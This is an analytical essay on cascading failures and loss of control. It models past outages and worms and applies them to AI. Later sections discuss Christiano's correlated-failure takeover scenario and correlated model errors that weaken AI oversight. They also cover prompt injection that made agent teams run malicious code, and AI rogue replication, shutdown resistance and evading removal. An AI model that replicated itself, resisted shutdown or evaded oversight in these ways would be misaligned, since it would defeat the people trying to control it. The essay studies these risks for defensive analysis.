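When m is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of components, but it may still die out early. If each failure causes two others with probability 0.6 and none otherwise, m is 1.2. The cascade dies out if the first failure causes no others, or if it causes two and the cascades they start both die out. The chance of dying out, q, therefore satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The correct value here is the smaller solution, two thirds.

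The model assumes that m stays constant, that failures act independently and that there are always more components that can fail. It also leaves out repair. A cascade of 100 failures might end within a minute or last for years, so m affects how severe a cascade is but not how long it lasts.

The value of m also does not describe common-cause failures, where it can be zero even when everything fails. Such failures can make a backup much less effective. If a main system and its backup each fail 1 per cent of the time and do so independently, both fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If half of the main system's failures come from a fault that also disables the backup, both fail together about 0.5 per cent of the time, or fifty times as often.

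#### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models a case in which damage makes further damage more likely. It considers two networks, such as power stations and the communications hubs that control them. Each power station is paired with one hub, and neither works without the other. A station or hub also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. Removing some power stations therefore disables their hubs, which splits the communications network. Hubs cut off from the main cluster then fail, and so do the power stations paired with them.

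Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working when the cascade ends. For large random networks, one network on its own satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

while for two interdependent networks

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node belongs to the main cluster. The second equation squares it because a node and its partner must both belong to the cluster.

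A single network with four links per node shrinks gradually and falls apart only when three quarters of its nodes have gone. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after the loss of about 39 per cent. At that point the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31 per cent to almost none, so someone watching the networks decline would have little warning.

Real infrastructure differs from the model in ways that mostly make it safer. In the model, every node depends entirely on exactly one partner, a node outside the main cluster fails completely, and nobody repairs anything. But a real telephone exchange usually has batteries, and a power station can often run for a while without its usual communications. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that the collapse becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Sienicki and Sienicki add that applying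 the result to infrastructure requires evidence about its dependencies and protections.

### Dependency: the blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million inhabitants. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the control room of the utility FirstEnergy lost its alarms shortly after 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. Operators could still see valid measurements on their screens, but no alarm drew attention to dangerous ones, and the operators did not know the alarms had stopped.

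At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its work, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later, making this a small common-cause failure within the larger accident.

Computer staff received automatic messages about the servers but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, though the alarms were still frozen. After 15:42 they discussed a full restart with the operators. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious, and a restart would have left the operators with even less information until it finished.

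By then FirstEnergy was losing high-voltage lines to contact with trees, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a protective relay disconnected Sammis–Star, an important line. The relay had measured heavy current and low voltage, the same readings a distant short circuit would produce, but there was no short circuit. Because the relay worked as designed, the disconnection is a good example of Perrow's unplanned interactions.

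According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, this was the last point at which anyone could have averted the cascade. The response window, the time in which people can still stop a failure, had closed before most of the blackout began. For about three minutes, the grid settled after each new loss. Then the losses came faster because fewer lines had to carry more power, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. In the branching model, this means m rose during the cascade.

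The failure stopped spreading without human help. The surges weakened with distance, and denser networks of high-voltage lines absorbed them. Protective relays, the same kind of device that had spread the failure in Ohio, helped contain it by cutting the northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation to meet demand after automatic cuts to some customers' supply.

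Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Common cause: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and looks for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the rules used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon's attempt to read the missing value crashed the whole computer. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so neither tests nor ordinary use had exposed the mismatch.

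Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the shared fault also disrupted services that depended on them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that already had it restarted, loaded the file and crashed again before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after entering a recovery key for an encrypted disk. Some organisations reportedly kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. By 29 July about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

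The failure did not spread from one computer to another, so the branching model would not have predicted it. The size of the failure depended on how many customers received the same file before anyone noticed. Recovery took days because the fault also prevented the usual repair, which was to send out another update.

### Feedback: the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission jointly wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Marron (2010) quotes the report's explanation at length in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

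At 14:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures based on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

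High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. They try not to hold many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

A rough calculation shows how such a loop could sustain itself. If each contract the program sells leads to v contracts of trading in the next minute, the program sells 0.09v more. This 0.09v is m in the branching model, and it exceeds 1 when v is above about 11. A contract that fast traders pass back and forth can count towards volume many times. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports a burst in which these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but made net purchases of only about 200. Volume was high even though few people wanted to hold the contracts for sale.

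The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 14:45:28 a circuit breaker, a preset mechanism that pauses or disconnects a system when a limit is crossed, stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised after trading resumed, according to the official findings quoted in Mother Jones' *what caused flash crash* (2010). The pause interrupted the feedback without repairing or replacing any component. The selling program was unchanged and ran until 14:51, by then selling into a rising market, as FOW reports.

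The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares, as many firms withdrew their offers to trade. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports trades at prices from under a penny to $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering almost as fast. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, but a blackout cannot be undone in this way.

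*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared trading records from the day of the crash with those of the previous three days and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This supports the view that normal behaviour became harmful under unusual conditions, without any machine malfunctioning. The regulators' 2010 report found no market manipulation behind the crash, but American authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to it. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. How much any one participant contributed to the crash is still disputed.

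### Christiano's correlated failure

None of these three failures came close to a lasting loss of control. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a failure of many automated systems at once might lead to one.

In his scenario, companies and governments have handed much of business, law enforcement and defence to AI systems. Training has produced some systems that seek influence, because influence is useful for many goals and behaving well in training is one way to gain it. These systems behave well while people can still correct them. Occasionally a system fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, and people deal with it. If they deal with small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would lead them to pay for stronger protection.

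Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts several systems in conditions unlike those of their training. Their failures worsen the disturbance and cause more systems to fail. Frightened people make mistakes too. People would need the same systems to restore order, but some of them no longer have a reason to cooperate, because they can expect more influence after the catastrophe than before it. People cannot get rid of those systems once the catastrophe is over.

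Christiano offers this as a picture of what may happen if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He thinks it more likely than not that people will solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The argument has four main premises:

- One shock makes many AI systems fail together, through shared weaknesses or because they set each other off.
- Those systems run services that people need in order to recover.
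- People have no adequate fallback, a way to perform an essential function without the failed system.
- Some of the systems keep their influence afterwards and are capable enough to prevent their removal.

All three historical cases support the first premise for ordinary automation. Many components can fail within minutes, even when each one works as its designers intended.

The second premise has partial support. FirstEnergy lost the alarms that its operators needed to notice the problem, and it came to consider a full restart of the system too dangerous. The CrowdStrike fault blocked remote repair. In both cases, though, responders could use resources that the failure had not reached to recover.

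| Case | Spread | Recovery | What recovery relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | About 7 minutes | Up to 4 days; over a week in parts of Ontario | Repairable equipment, staff, the rest of the grid |
| CrowdStrike update | 78 minutes | About 10 days for nearly all machines | Technicians who could reach the machines |
| Flash Crash | Minutes | Minutes for most prices; hours to cancel trades | A pause, willing buyers, exchange rules |

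The cases therefore count against the third premise, at least for the societies where they happened. People had fallbacks, though these were slow and expensive. That could change if staff lost the manual skills these repairs require, or if technicians worked mainly through AI systems.

The cases offer no evidence for or against the fourth premise, because none of the failed systems opposed repair. The crashed computers did not prevent technicians from finding the faulty file, and the selling program stopped once it had sold its contracts. People's success in these cases therefore does not show how well they would do against a system that resisted. Without the fourth premise, the scenario could still be a terrible disaster, but the survivors could start rebuilding without a system working to undo their repairs.

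Some researchers object that the most influential AI systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. The world's leaders could likewise do terrible damage if they all staged coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. One reply is that such failures need little coordination. During China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders seized power for themselves without a binding agreement to act together. Another objection is that the scenario is vague about which systems must fail and how well they must cooperate, so it does not distinguish shocks that people could recover from and those they could not. It also leaves open whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure. This criticism seems fair, and answering it would require a list of the particular services that recovery depends on.

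### Do AI systems fail together?

Several experiments bear on Christiano's first premise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On four-option questions, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

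In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities grow, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher scores to models that resemble it.

When one model checks another's work, more mistakes go unnoticed if the two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly, and the checker notices a mistake only when its own answer differs. With four options and independent errors, both give the same wrong answer to 0.33 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If the checker instead errs on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, mistakes go unnoticed on 3 per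 cent of questions (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), nine times as many.

Agreement between models on a test does not mean they will fail together under a shared shock. Some of the agreement may come from the test itself, since a question with a wrong official answer causes every accurate model to be marked wrong. A model deployed in a bank also has different instructions, tools and safeguards from the same model in a hospital, which may prevent one weakness from affecting both. The results make it doubtful that buying models from several companies provides independent protection, but they do not show how likely a correlated failure is.

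*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how failures pass from one agent to another by inserting agents that made mistakes into teams working on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams where one agent directed two others that could also consult each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the two other structures tested. The arrangement of the agents therefore made a large difference, much as denser networks did in the 2003 blackout.

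A deliberate attack can do more damage than an ordinary mistake. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) placed hostile instructions on web pages that teams of agents would read. Teams using OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the attackers' code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the software that coordinated them. Attacks could succeed even when the individual agents would have refused a harmful request, because one agent passed the instructions to another as if they were part of the job. This is another example of interactive complexity, though the teams were small and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

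None of these experiments tested recovery. The researchers could end each trial at any time, and the agents did not run anything needed to end it.

### When spread prevents recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a cascade can disrupt the response to it. A communications failure hinders the emergency services, which delays repairs and prolongs the communications failure. A society may still have the equipment and the experts but be unable to get them to the right place. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they all rely on the same network.

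Suppose engineers need telephones to coordinate the restart of a power grid, and the telephone exchanges have eight hours of battery power. A six-hour restart would finish before the batteries ran out, but a ten-hour restart would stall when the telephones failed. The delay would turn a ten-hour blackout into one with no obvious end, even though the original fault had not grown.

Even this would probably be a contained failure, since people could drive a diesel generator to the exchanges or carry messages by hand. Spread makes a failure more severe, but the loss of control would last only if those alternatives were gone too, along with the knowledge and resources to rebuild them, or if something kept undoing the repairs.

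## How a system can keep running after people try to stop it

After the CrowdStrike outage, a repaired computer stayed repaired, but that isn't true of every failure. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one computer ends a program that runs only there, but if other computers run copies, the process continues, and one of them may later reinfect the first.

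Access can also outlast the program that obtained it. The agents that took over one of OpenAI's server clusters in July 2026 used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Even when a company knows that a program has spread, it may lack the authority to stop it. The company can shut down its own machines, but it usually has no right to touch a customer's laptop or a server abroad. Thousands of owners may therefore have to act, many of whom don't know that they have anything to stop.

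Sienicki and Sienicki point out that isolation and agreed shutdown procedures can keep a system under control even when it is spread over many machines, and that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. Stopping the system depends largely on whether people remove copies faster than new ones appear.

### When copies die out

Suppose each running copy of a program makes new copies at an average rate r, and people remove each copy at an average rate d. This is a birth–death model, which biologists use for small populations. The next thing to happen to a copy is either that it makes another, with probability r/(r + d), or that someone removes it, with probability d/(r + d). Let q be the chance that a population starting from one copy eventually dies out. As in the branching model of cascades, both lines must die out if the first copy makes another, so

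q = d/(r + d) + [r/(r + d)] × q²

The two solutions are 1 and d/r. The population is certain to die out if r is at most d, and otherwise dies out with probability d/r.

If each copy makes two more a week on average (r = 2) and people remove each copy after a week on average (d = 1), an outbreak that starts from one copy has a one-half chance of dying out. An outbreak that has reached ten copies dies out only if all ten lines do, which has a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent. Removing copies early is therefore far more effective than the same effort later.

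If defenders raise d to 3, they will eventually eliminate every copy without having to find them all at once. The population then shrinks on average by a factor of e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, each week, so after seven weeks, about one of 1,000 copies is left.

A single sweep is much less reliable. If there are 1,000 copies and the sweep misses each with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one survives is

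1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

To get the chance that any copy survives below 5 per cent, the sweep could miss no more than about one copy in 20,000. Some survivors would die out, however. If r and d return to 2 and 1 after the sweep, each surviving copy has an even chance of starting a line that lasts. The chance of a lasting return after a sweep that removes 99.9 per cent of copies is then 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39 per cent.

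These figures assume constant rates and independent misses. In practice, r falls as the program runs out of vulnerable machines, and a sweep may miss many copies for the same reason, such as a network that nobody searched. Defenders can also lower r by fixing the flaw that lets the program spread. If they clean a machine without fixing the flaw, the program can infect it again.

### The Morris worm

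In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without action by users. The internet then linked more than 500 networks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, about a tenth of the network, which GAO put at just over 60,000 machines.

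The worm kept copying itself, often onto machines that already had it, until the copies used so much computing power that the machines became almost useless. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. The worm took up a great deal of computer and staff time, but it destroyed no files and did no permanent damage.

Nobody was in charge of the response to the worm. GAO's 1989 testimony to Congress, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks*, lists the lack of a central point for security among the weaknesses that helped the worm spread. The response probably succeeded anyway because each site's administrators could clean their own machines and had an urgent reason to. The defenders were also lucky that the worm had no destructive function. GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage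 and exposed sensitive information.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared twenty years later, gave most of its victims no such reason to act. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the Department of Homeland Security commissioned, describes its spread and the response. About a month before the worm appeared in November 2008, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw that Conficker used, but in January 2009 an estimated 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it. A second version also spread through USB sticks. A year after Conficker's release, it was on between five and thirteen million computers.

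The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that somebody can direct remotely. Every day each computer generated the same list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. Whoever controlled the botnet needed to register only one of these addresses, while defenders had to block all of them.

Microsoft, internet registries, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, formed the Conficker Working Group to block the addresses that the Conficker worm could contact for instructions. The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with all of those countries' registries.

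A rough calculation shows how this change favoured the author. If defenders block each address with 99.99 per cent reliability, they miss at least one of 250 addresses on about 2.5 per cent of days. With 50,000 addresses, they miss five on an average day. These figures overstate the advantage, because the author had to find and register a missed address, and each computer checked only 500 of the 50,000 a day. One open address would therefore have reached about 1 per cent of the computers in a day.

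The group made two known mistakes, both in March 2009, and the author used them to update nearly a million computers to the new version. The updated computers could also exchange updates directly, without the addresses. In April the author used these direct connections to install a program meant to frighten people into buying fake antivirus software. The program removed itself in May but left the direct connections in place, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*. The Rendon Group found no sign of further updates by the time of its review.

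#### Why the infections remained

The group had largely cut Conficker off from its author, but the infections remained. Conficker disabled antivirus programs and blocked websites that could have helped its victims. It also used little of a computer's power, so many owners did not notice it. People who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer could reinfect it when they plugged the stick back in. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose machines had been reinfected after cleaning, and wrote a tool to protect cleaned machines.

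Members of the Working Group told the Rendon Group that removal had been an "absolute failure", though some thought it had never been a realistic goal. Almost all considered the blocking a success. They were judging their own work and reviewed the draft, but later data support both judgments. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed almost six years of records from the blocked addresses, which logged every infected computer that tried to contact them. The attackers had abandoned the botnet, yet nearly a million machines were still infected. Conficker seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced machines running Windows XP, an old version of Windows. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined.

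Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have judged the neutralised botnet too small a threat to justify contacting customers. If so, Conficker's long survival is weak evidence that people could not have removed it. It does show that a program can last for years when the people who would have to remove it gain little from doing so. The remaining machines still posed some risk because some also belonged to another botnet, GameoverZeus.

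Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system, which may keep running but cannot act freely, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before anyone relaxes the containment. The Working Group only contained the botnet, and had to keep working to do so. In 2008 the security company FireEye had tried the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, by registering its addresses before its operators could. FireEye could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the operators regained control.

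#### Infected machines and control over society

Phillip Porras, a researcher at SRI International, warned in 2009 that in the worst case someone could use Conficker to disrupt whole countries or the internet itself. Its only known large-scale use was to sell fake software. Fear of publicity may have deterred Conficker's author from doing anything more ambitious, or the Working Group may have made it too difficult.

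Even the attack that Porras feared would not by itself have been a lasting loss of control. Someone who controlled five million computers could disrupt services or steal data, but couldn't prevent owners from wiping their machines or stop governments, hospitals and power companies from building replacements. Conficker thus resembles the hypothetical router program, which persisted for ten years without affecting any important outcome.

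### Persistence that serves an objective

The Morris worm followed fixed rules and had no objective. It would have kept copying itself even if this served nobody's purpose. Conficker's persistence seemed more purposeful because a person was revising the worm in response to the defenders. Once the Working Group cut that person off, the worm's methods stopped changing.

An AI agent might adapt to attempts to stop it without a person updating it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that staying in operation or gaining more resources can help a system complete almost any task, even if survival isn't one of its final goals. Whether a system tries to do either depends on its objective and constraints. Gruetzemacher cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can resist shutdown, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack agreed to tests that would probably end their own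 runs. The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that AI systems have a general drive to survive.

If an agent resisted removal, the method that worked against Conficker might fail, because each copy could look for new ways to spread or hide, as Conficker's author did. However, each infected machine would have to be powerful enough to run the agent. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on many devices, persuade or deceive people into helping it, or restart when people relax the restrictions.

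In 2024 METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, in which an AI system outside human control obtains money and computing power, uses them to run more copies of itself, and evades attempts to shut those copies down. The steps can reinforce each other, since more copies may obtain more resources. In the birth–death model, resources raise r and evasion lowers d. The threat model describes what would have to happen, but it is not evidence that any system has done it.

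People could also launch such a system on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this as a separate threat from an agent that replicates on its own initiative. A criminal who releases an AI worm supplies the objective, so the model needs no tendency to resist its developer. Cutting Conficker off from its operators largely stopped it, but this might not stop an AI worm if the model could adapt without further instructions.

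### What replication tests have found

Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. The best published series of tests, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, uses tasks from a benchmark called RepliBench. The benchmark breaks replication into parts such as passing a financial company's identity checks, renting a cloud computer and setting up a copy of the system there.

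In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, in which they had to obtain money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to those machines.

These percentages are not the chance that a model could replicate in the real world, where it would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages and could try each only once, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4). Repeated attempts would raise that figure, but each failure might alert someone. The institute stresses that its tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In a summary of the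 same findings, it explains that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being prompted. The institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts.

That assessment covers models released up to October 2025, so it probably understates what current models can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that models can break into other computers and copy themselves there, including two models small enough to run on consumer hardware. This is directly relevant to one of the stages at which the institute's models had struggled. However, a small model is easier to install and run than a leading one, and installing a copy once doesn't show that it could survive determined efforts to remove it.

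*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly, as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. One of its experiments tests whether agents copy themselves when given the job of balancing an AI service's workload. Starting extra copies is an ordinary way to balance a workload, so an agent that did so might only be doing its job. Ignoring an explicit limit on copies would be stronger evidence of a control problem. A separate, newer experiment tests replication under the threat of termination, with an automated process periodically cutting back the deployed services to reclaim resources. This is closer to a contest between copying and removal than a test of separate skills is.

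### A threshold for groups of agents

In the birth–death model, each copy acts alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents cooperate to add more agents. They count an agent as part of the population only if it is running and can help add others, so a stolen copy of a model's files doesn't count until somebody or something runs it.

In each round of their model, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because they exhaust their budgets or someone shuts them down. With probability p, an attempt to expand succeeds and adds an average of κ new members for each existing one. The population grows if

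κp > μ

For agents that work alone, p depends on how capable each agent is, and the number of agents makes no difference to whether growth is possible. If agents pool their work, p can rise with their number, N. Under Crawley and Tanaka's assumptions about how agents search for a way to expand, it takes the form

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−a)

where p₁ is the chance of success for one agent and a measures how much cooperation helps.

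With invented values of 0.02 for p₁, 0.05 for a and 0.2 for μ/κ, the population shrinks if it has fewer than about 58 members and grows if it has more. In a safety test with 20 agents, the group would die out, and testers could wrongly conclude that a group of 100 would too. If p₁ rises to 0.05, the threshold falls to about 31. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.

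Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. Its threshold depends on the generous assumption that a joint success adds members in proportion to the size of the group. If a success added a fixed number of members instead, losses would overtake additions as the group grew, and its size would level off. They also acknowledge that a large group might be easier to detect, which would raise μ, and that available computers might become scarce, which would lower κ. The model is a good reason not to rely on small tests, but it gives no reason to expect any particular group to grow.

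### From survival to power

A system that survived would cause a lasting loss of control only if it had far more resources than Conficker did and people could not take them away.

Computing hardware is an early obstacle. A model with 40 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at half a byte each, takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would need at least 16 such cards to hold it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised equipment to run.

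A large model would also be harder to hide than Conficker, which used little of each computer's capacity. The model would occupy most of an expensive server that the owner probably wanted for something else. It could still steal the computing power it needed. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, which also takes a lot of computing power, and Crawley and Tanaka regard this as a precedent for what misaligned agents might do.

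A system that rented its hardware would need an income. If a server that can run one copy costs $20 an hour, a thousand copies would cost $480,000 a day. Asghari and colleagues describe the fraud ring that used Conficker as a $72 million operation, and that sum would run a thousand copies for 150 days. Copies that each earned more than $20 an hour would pay for themselves, but only while they could keep and spend the money.

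Defenders can freeze accounts, cancel stolen credentials and make cloud companies check who their customers are. It may be easier to stop a large purchase of computing power than to prevent all the fraud that might pay for it, but some of the many sellers will check less carefully than others. Identity checks may also protect less than they appear to, since models did best at the stages of obtaining money and computing power in the UK institute's simplified tests.

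Gruetzemacher lists five parts of the physical economy that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. A system might survive in one region with only some of these. Defenders could try to cut off any of the five, but an emergency shutdown of networks or power could itself do enormous harm.

Without capable robots, a system would need people to repair power stations, replace failed chips and keep data centres cool. It might pay them, deceive them or find some who wanted to help. A government might also shelter it, and defenders elsewhere would then have no authority over the machines. These arrangements would be vulnerable because workers can quit, investigators can expose a deception and governments can change their minds.

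A system that a bank or hospital has deployed on purpose already has servers, electricity and maintenance staff, and it can run openly. One that starts with stolen access would have to acquire all this support while people were trying to take it away.

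## When people can stop a system but depend on it too much to do so

A bank knows which servers run its payment software and can switch them off in minutes. But it can still pay wages the next morning only if it has an alternative, such as staff who know the old procedure or another supplier with spare capacity. Being able to switch a system off is of little use to people who cannot accept the consequences. FirstEnergy's operators were in this position in August 2003, when they decided against a full restart of their control software.

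### The cost of stopping

Let S be the cost of stopping a system today, including everything people lose before a substitute works. Let h be the harm the system does each year, and T the number of years ahead that the decision-makers consider. If stopping ends the harm, it is worth the cost when

S < hT

In a hypothetical example, a government agency automates its housing benefit payments. The software wrongly refuses some applicants, causing £20 million of harm every year. The agency looks five years ahead, so it estimates the harm of continuing at £100 million. Meanwhile, its case workers retire, its records become unreadable without the software, and the firms that competed for the contract move into other business. All amounts in the table are in millions of pounds.

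| Years after automation | Hiring and training staff | Rebuilding records | Finding another supplier | Cost of stopping | Harm over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 110 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 180 | 100 |

At the start, stopping the software would cost the agency much less than it would save. By year four, stopping would cost more than the agency expects to save, so the problem has escalated even though the software makes the same mistakes and does no more damage each year.

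The result depends heavily on T, the number of years of harm the decision-maker counts. A minister who expects to leave office in two years compares S, the cost of stopping, with £40 million of harm, and by year two would refuse to stop the system. Over twenty years the harm comes to £400 million, more than any cost of stopping in the table. Repeatedly choosing not to stop can therefore cost far more than stopping at the start, even if each choice looks sensible.

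Decision-makers could realistically give the harm too little weight, because the refused applicants bear most of it while the agency bears the expense and embarrassment of stopping. If they give it only a fraction a of its true weight, they stop the system when S < ahT. With a at 0.1, ahT is £10 million, so they would not stop the system even at the start, when stopping would cost £30 million.

S is the cost of an abrupt stop, though. It might be much cheaper for the agency to keep the software running while it trains staff and builds a replacement. Dependence becomes a lasting loss of control only if the system can't be replaced gradually either, because nobody has the means or because those who do refuse and nobody can make them. A government can afford £180 million, so the agency's failure is still contained.

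### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The cost of replacing staff depends partly on how fast people lose skills they no longer use. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the process and take over if something goes wrong. The operator needs manual skill to take over and a good understanding of the process to find the fault. Operators normally gain both by running the plant, which is the job the designers have automated.

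Bainbridge describes studies in which operators had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform more like a beginner. He also has to take over under unusual conditions, so he may need more skill than when he ran the plant by hand every day. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

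She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to do the work by hand, an advantage later generations would not have. At the benefits agency, stopping the system might look easy for a decade and then quickly become much harder as the former case workers retired.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

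In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI and 25.3 per cent among those they examined with it. Even with AI, the doctors did no better than they had before it arrived.

The centres assigned AI days at random only after they had introduced the AI, so the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The change in workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use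 of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have helped to decide between these explanations.

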